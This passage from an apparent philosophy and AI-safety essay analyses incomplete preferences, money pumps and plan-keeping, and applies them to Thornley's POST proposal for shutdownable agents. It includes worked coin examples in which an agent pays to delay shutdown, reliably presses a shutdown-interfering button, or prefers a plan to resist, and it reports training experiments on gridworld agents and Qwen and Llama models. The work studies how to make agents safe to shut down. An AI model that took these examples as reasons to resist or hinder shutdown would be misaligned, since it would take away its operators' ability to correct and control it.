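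Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract under which John stops vetoing the move to anchovy and David stops vetoing the move to pepperoni. This contract may not suit both men if one kind of offer is more common than the other, so Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide whether each veto is waived. Suppose the committee starts with mushroom on 40 evenings and can trade it for anchovy, and starts with anchovy on 100 evenings and can trade it for pepperoni.

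| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 40 | 100 | 0 | 180 | 340 |
| Both waive them | 0 | 40 | 100 | 340 | 320 |
| John waives his, David waives his with a 40 percent chance | 0 | 100 | 40 | 220 | 380 |

If both waive their vetoes, David does worse than before. With the 40 percent chance, the committee can expect anchovy as often as at the start, and 40 evenings of mushroom become 40 evenings of pepperoni, so both members gain. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind will tend to bind themselves in ways that complete their preferences, and that only an agent that maximises a single utility function has nothing to gain from doing so.

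The committee's loss comes from its veto rule, which makes it consider each offer separately and trade only for something it prefers to what it has. This is the status quo policy, and *There are no coherence theorems* objects that it can miss a sure gain. An agent that compared whole plans would see that the last row of the table beats the first row on both scores. It could then adopt that plan and keep to it under the conservative rule, because at each trade it has a preferential gap between the two pizzas. John and David need a contract because either of them can veto a trade on the night, whereas a single agent needs only to keep to its plan.

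Wentworth and Lorell could reply that agents rarely know which trades will come up. But an agent can treat the trades it is unsure of as chance events. An agent with no idea that a better trade is coming may miss it, but it can't see this as a reason to change its preferences beforehand.

Their argument is stronger when someone with foresight sets the dispositions of an agent who has none, as a designer might. Even then, completing the agent's preferences need not help. Suppose that the agent will face one of two trees:

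- It can stop with A, or go on to a choice between B and A plus $100.
- It can stop with B, or go on to a choice between A and B plus $100.

The agent doesn't look ahead, so it treats the first node of either tree as a plain choice between A and B, and picks A with probability p. It misses a sure $100 if it stops with A in one tree or with B in the other. If the trees are equally likely, the probability of this is

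½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

Making the agent always choose A, or always choose B, doesn't change this. If the tree in which it can stop with A has a probability of 60 percent, always choosing B reduces the risk of missing the $100 to 40 percent. An agent that looks ahead never misses the $100 in either tree, and it doesn't need to complete its preferences to do so.

A related argument makes completing one's preferences an option in the tree. Suppose the agent tosses a coin at each node of the tree in which it can stop with A. It ends up with A half the time, B a quarter of the time and A plus $100 a quarter of the time. Now add an earlier node at which it can arrange for a random draw to fix its preferences, so that it always goes on and then takes A plus $100 with probability three quarters and B with probability one quarter. Its chance of getting B is unchanged, and its chance of getting A has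 become a chance of getting A plus $100. It should therefore prefer to complete its preferences, and an exploiter could charge it for doing so.

The arithmetic is correct, but the argument works only against an agent that sometimes stops with A. An agent with a maximal plan never stops there, because A plus $100 is available and it prefers that to A, so it would gain nothing by settling its preferences in advance.

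### Selecting without preferring

The coin-tossing agent needs a way to settle the matter once, which is less than a new preference. Danan (2010), in *Randomization vs. Selection*, shows that people who systematically randomise between options they can't compare may make a chain of decisions that loses them money. They can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of the options. When people are indifferent between options, randomising leaves them no worse off than selecting.

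The single-souring tree, in which the academic can keep A or go on to choose between B and A minus $100, shows how the difference can arise. If she tosses a coin at both nodes, she has a one in four chance of going on and then taking A minus $100, which means paying $100 for a post she already had. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer B to A minus $100 and would have no reason to toss a coin at the second node. If she has a gap instead, she has to choose a plan and keep to it to avoid the loss. She can still use a coin to choose between the plan for A and the plan for B, if she tosses it only once and abides by the result.

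Choosing a plan doesn't protect the academic from every loss that completing her preferences would have prevented. If she didn't know in the autumn what she would be able to do in the spring, she might still write the short paper and then teach the seminar. Someone who always gave teaching and research equal weight would have taught the course and written the long paper, even without foresight. This is an advantage of complete preferences, though it can't support a money-pump argument.

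She can get much of this advantage by adopting a general policy, such as giving the two values equal weight whenever her preferences leave a choice open. She never prefers to depart from the policy, so under the conservative rule she keeps to it. Wherever the policy applies, she will act like someone whose preferences give the values equal weight. Unlike that person, though, she could drop the policy in the spring and teach the seminar without choosing against her preferences.

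## Artificial agents that have preference gaps and keep plans

Whether the academic keeps or fills her preference gap matters mainly to her, but an artificial agent's gaps matter to other people too, because one proposal for making such agents safe relies on their having gaps and keeping them.

The proposal responds to the shutdown problem of designing a capable agent that pursues its goals well and still lets people turn it off. Most goals give an agent some reason to resist shutdown, since it can usually achieve more by running for longer. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, cites two theorems suggesting that agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about when shutdown comes. Such an agent is neutral between a short run and a long one only if it values them exactly equally. Adding a single coin to the long run would then give it a reason to resist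 shutdown, while adding the coin to the short run instead would give it a reason to seek shutdown.

Thornley therefore suggests training agents to have preferences between trajectories (possible runs from start to shutdown) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). The resulting gaps are wider than the academic's. If one of the two salaries were halved, she might well take the other job, but under POST no improvement to a long trajectory, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one.

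### Whether the agent has to be rational

Thornley considers the worry that a capable agent might notice that someone could exploit its preference gaps, and so complete its preferences as a precaution. The gaps would then disappear just as the agent became powerful enough for them to matter. Versions of this worry go back to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk.

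He answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. Gustafsson and others think this is irrational because, in their view, a preference between two options should not depend on what happened earlier. But he thinks it matters little whether artificial agents are irrational in this sense. A designer only needs to know that an agent can keep to a plan, which nobody denies, and that training can produce an agent that does.

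This separates two questions that the academic's case combines. To defend her preferences, one has to show that declining the exploiter's first offer would not be a mistake. The designer only needs to predict what the agent will do. If its policy never leads it to a dominated outcome, the agent has no reason to change its preferences to avoid exploitation, whether or not the policy is rational. The policy could be the conservative rule, the refusal rule or something else with the same effect.

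Gustafsson's objection would still matter if very capable agents came to respect separability for its own sake. Such an agent might stop letting its plan decide between options that its preferences leave open, and it would then have a motive for completing its preferences. But it is hard to see what would make an agent change in this way. It does not have to give up anything it prefers in order to keep to its plan, so neither training nor its own reasoning about consequences counts against keeping to it.

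Thornley also defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. By this definition, an agent that reliably keeps its plan has a preference at the last node, even if it had none at the start. Its preferences therefore depend on the past, as Gustafsson objects, although on his own conception of preference the conservative rule leaves them unchanged. The behaviour that matters for shutdown is narrower, namely whether the agent will give something up to make one outcome more likely than another.

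### Two plans for six coins

Suppose an agent collects coins and compares two runs by their coins only if the runs are equally long. If it accepts shutdown now, it ends with 3 coins. It can also spend a coin to delay shutdown. If it then keeps running, it collects 6 coins in all and ends with 5. If it spends the coin but lets shutdown happen on time anyway, it ends with 2.

| Plan | Run | Coins kept |
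|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | short | 3 |
| Spend a coin and run on | long | 5 |
| Spend a coin, then accept shutdown | short | 2 |

The first plan dominates the last, because both runs are short and 3 coins are better than 2. The first and second plans are both maximal, since the agent has a preference gap between a short run with 3 coins and a long run with 5. The conservative rule will keep the agent on whichever one it picks. If it picked the second, it would pay to delay shutdown and then carry on as planned.

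An exploiter gets nothing from this agent, but its operators may not get what they wanted either, which was an agent that never pays to hasten or delay shutdown. Keeping to a plan only prevents the agent from paying for a delay and then not using it. An agent that consistently pays to stay on, or consistently pays to be off, makes no mistake by its own preferences.

### Trammelling

Sami Petersen wrote *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* with Thornley's proposal in mind. The paper's concern about trammelling, that an agent's preference gaps will stop showing in what it does, matters most here. Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent picks a currently acceptable plan, provided it did not earlier prefer another currently acceptable plan to that one. His reply to the concern, as with the mule, was that the agent could have picked another plan at the start.

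John Wentworth, who with David Lorell had argued that agents with gaps do better to complete their preferences, replied that this limits the effect of the gaps to the first moment, when the agent picks a plan. After that, the agent behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For shutdown, he wrote, it makes no difference that the agent might have picked another plan. If it happens to pick one on which nobody presses the button, it will then stop its operators from pressing the button.

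The coin example supports his point. Petersen's rule excludes only the plan that ends with 2 coins, and the operators have to deal with whichever of the other two plans the agent adopted. Petersen agreed that his rule alone does not make an agent safe to shut down, but replied that the agent needs several acceptable plans for another reason: only an agent that has no preference between them can be unwilling to give something up to switch.

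Lacking a preference is necessary for neutrality about shutdown, but it isn't sufficient. The academic has a preference gap between keeping A for certain and various gambles, and her preferences allow her either to pay a dollar to improve her chance of A or not to pay. An agent that is neutral about shutdown must refuse to pay every time.

Foresight can even make an agent reliably interfere with shutdown. Suppose it can accept shutdown with 3 coins, or press a button that opens a choice between a long run with 5 coins and a short run with 4. Every maximal plan begins with the button, because the short run with 4 coins beats the one with 3, and an agent that left the button alone would miss this sure gain. The agent would therefore always press it. It might then take the short run, so it need not be pressing the button in order to run for longer, but operators could not tell this from the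 first step.

### The condition that Thornley adds

Avoiding exploitation is not enough to make an agent neutral, so Thornley adds a further condition, called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts. Under this condition, an agent that has no preference between several outcomes prefers not to give anything up to make some of them more likely and others less likely. The condition applies to cases where every outcome stays possible whatever the agent does.

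Change the coin example so that the agent's choice affects only the probability of shutdown:

| Choice | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 3 coins, probability 0.9 | 6 coins, probability 0.1 |
| Resist | 2 coins, probability 0.1 | 5 coins, probability 0.9 |

Resisting costs a coin however long the run turns out to be. An agent that maximises its expected number of coins would resist, because

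accept: 0.9 · 3 + 0.1 · 6 = 3.3

resist: 0.1 · 2 + 0.9 · 5 = 4.7.

An agent that meets Thornley's condition would accept. It has no preference between the short run and the long one, so it gains nothing by moving probability from one to the other, and it would lose a coin either way. Thornley calls the general result Neutrality: the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between lengths of run. He thinks that resisting almost always uses up something the agent could have put towards its goals, if only time or computing power, so a neutral agent will almost never resist.

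Nothing in the case for plan-keeping implies this condition, and the academic's preferences violate it. She prefers one prospect to another only when her two rankings agree. Build an agent in the same way, with one ranking that counts a long run as worth b extra coins and another that counts it as worth b fewer. The first ranking values resisting over accepting by

4.7 − 3.3 + 0.8b = 1.4 + 0.8b.

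With b equal to 10, this is 9.4. On the other ranking, where the bonus is −10, it is −6.6. The rankings disagree, so the agent has a preference gap between resisting and accepting, and both choices are maximal. It could adopt a plan to resist and never prefer to abandon it.

Thornley defends the condition with the example of a wheel in an ice cream shop that decides which flavour a customer gets. A customer with no preference among the flavours would not bribe the staff to bias the wheel. Thornley says it would be strange for her to let the wheel decide on Monday but pay to bias it on Tuesday. This argument is persuasive for ice cream but less so for careers. The academic might let a coin decide between the two posts, and on another day pay a dollar for better odds of teaching, because teaching is better on one of the views she is torn between. She would waste money only if she also paid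 to shift the odds back, which she can avoid by keeping to a plan.

His other argument is about training and seems stronger. If an agent chooses at random between two cups of coffee, its user probably doesn't mind which one it brings. The user would mind if it spent money to get the left-hand cup, so ordinary training would discourage that. The argument works less well for shutdown. Users often care whether an agent runs long enough to finish a task, and training that rewards finished tasks could reward using resources to run longer.

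### What becomes of the gap in use

Thornley argues that, once deployed, such an agent will never face a choice between a run that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. Whatever it does, a competent agent gives every length some probability, because an agent that updates its beliefs on evidence can never raise a probability from zero. All its options are then lotteries over the same lengths. Given some further conditions, including transitivity, the agent ranks these lotteries completely. It scores each option by working out the option's expected value conditional on each length, then adding up these values, ignoring how likely each length is. Thornley calls this Neutrality+. In the example, accepting scores 3 + 6 = 9 and resisting scores 2 + 5 = 7.

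He remarks that the agent's preferences are effectively complete in deployment. The Precaution Money Pump therefore doesn't work there, because it requires choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

But ignoring the probabilities creates a different problem for plans. The proof that an agent never comes to prefer leaving a maximal plan relied on the independence axiom once chance was involved, and Neutrality+ violates that axiom. Suppose that before the agent chooses whether to resist, there is an even chance of a short run that yields 20 coins, with no choice to make. Otherwise it faces the choice in the table. At the start, it can compare two plans:

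accept: short runs average (0.5 · 20 + 0.45 · 3) / 0.95 ≈ 11.9 coins; long runs yield 6; total 17.9

resist: short runs average (0.5 · 20 + 0.05 · 2) / 0.55 ≈ 18.4 coins; long runs yield 5; total 23.4.

The agent prefers the plan to resist because resisting turns most of the poor short runs into long ones, which raises the average of the short runs that remain. But if the lucky event doesn't happen and the agent reaches the choice, it prefers to accept, by 9 to 7.

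This agent is in the same position as the man with the raffle ticket. Under the conservative rule, it drops its plan and accepts shutdown, as its operators want. If it kept to plans even against its preferences, it would resist. At the start, it would also give up a coin in every outcome to bind itself to resisting, since that plan would still score 21.4. A stronger disposition to keep plans, or access to a commitment device, would therefore make the agent less safe.

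Thornley discusses a related exception, in which an agent takes having resisted and survived as evidence of its own power, so long runs look better to it after resistance. He expects such cases to matter little in practice, partly because such an agent would do best to put very little into resisting and so would seldom succeed. That reply does not apply to the coin example, because resisting helps there by changing which runs are short, and a feeble effort would change few of them.

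### What experiments have tested

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to train agents to satisfy POST and tried it on simple agents in a gridworld, a small grid in which an agent moves from cell to cell. The agent collects coins of different values before its time runs out, and can step on a button that gives it more time. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks and tested them on 200 grids that were not used in training.

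During training, an agent plays the same grid 32 times without any memory of its earlier runs. Its reward for coins shrinks if it has often chosen the same length before. With two lengths, the reward in run i is the share of the available coins it collected, multiplied by

0.9 to the power a − (i − 1)/2,

where a is the number of earlier runs of the length it has now chosen. If it has taken the long run four times out of four, a fifth long run earns 0.81 of the normal reward and a short one earns about 1.23 times as much. Because the agent can't remember what it did, it can't alternate, and its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

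The method largely works. The later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports that, on new grids, agents trained by two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a measure of how evenly they chose between lengths, where 1 means a perfectly even split. They also collected about 74 percent of the coins available at the length they chose. The researchers also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on written choices between a good and a bad run of each length. Training lowered the average probability of choosing the long run from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama. Both models almost never chose the bad run of either length.

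A second test used choices that did not appear in training, like the one between accepting and resisting shutdown. In these choices, influencing shutdown always raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Llama | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Training the models to choose evenly between lengths therefore partly carried over to not accepting a loss for a longer run. This gives some support to Thornley's claim that agents will come to satisfy the added condition without being trained on it directly. But Neutrality requires that agents never accept such a loss, and after training the models still assigned a probability of 23 to 30 percent to accepting one. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when that would have improved its score at every length, so it may have learned to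 avoid the subject instead of weighing the losses.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that agents of this kind would be competent. He compares them to someone who argues that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will wish he hadn't paid. This ignores that paying affects whether he goes to jail, and a neutral agent likewise ignores its influence over how long it runs. Thornley answers a similar comparison, with someone who refuses to pay a shady character $10 to protect his car. That person would rather pay and have an intact windshield than not pay and have a smashed one, whereas the agent has no preference between a long run and a short one, so it reasons correctly by its own preferences. Its owners may still prefer more coins. In the example with probabilities, a neutral agent collects 1.4 fewer coins on average, and Thorstad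 shows that the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins would be a more natural measure of usefulness, but avoid it because an agent that scored well on it would prefer longer runs. Further training by owners who want those coins may therefore threaten the gap more than an exploiter with a money pump does.

None of these experiments tests whether a trained agent keeps a plan. The language models faced one choice per prompt. The gridworld agents made several moves in a row, and an agent that headed for the button and then turned back might run out of time before reaching a coin, much as the academic loses $100 by changing course. But the share of coins collected doesn't distinguish coins lost this way from coins the agent failed to find. Once an agent has pressed the only button, its remaining choices are all between runs of the same length,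 so it faces no second preference gap.

The untested case matters because a model that has learned to choose evenly between run lengths at every choice is like the academic when she tosses a coin at both nodes of the single-souring tree. If it faced the first coin example in two steps, it would end with 2 coins one time in four, when it could have had 3 in a run of the same length. To avoid this, it would have to randomise only once, between whole plans, and then follow the plan it picked, as she would.
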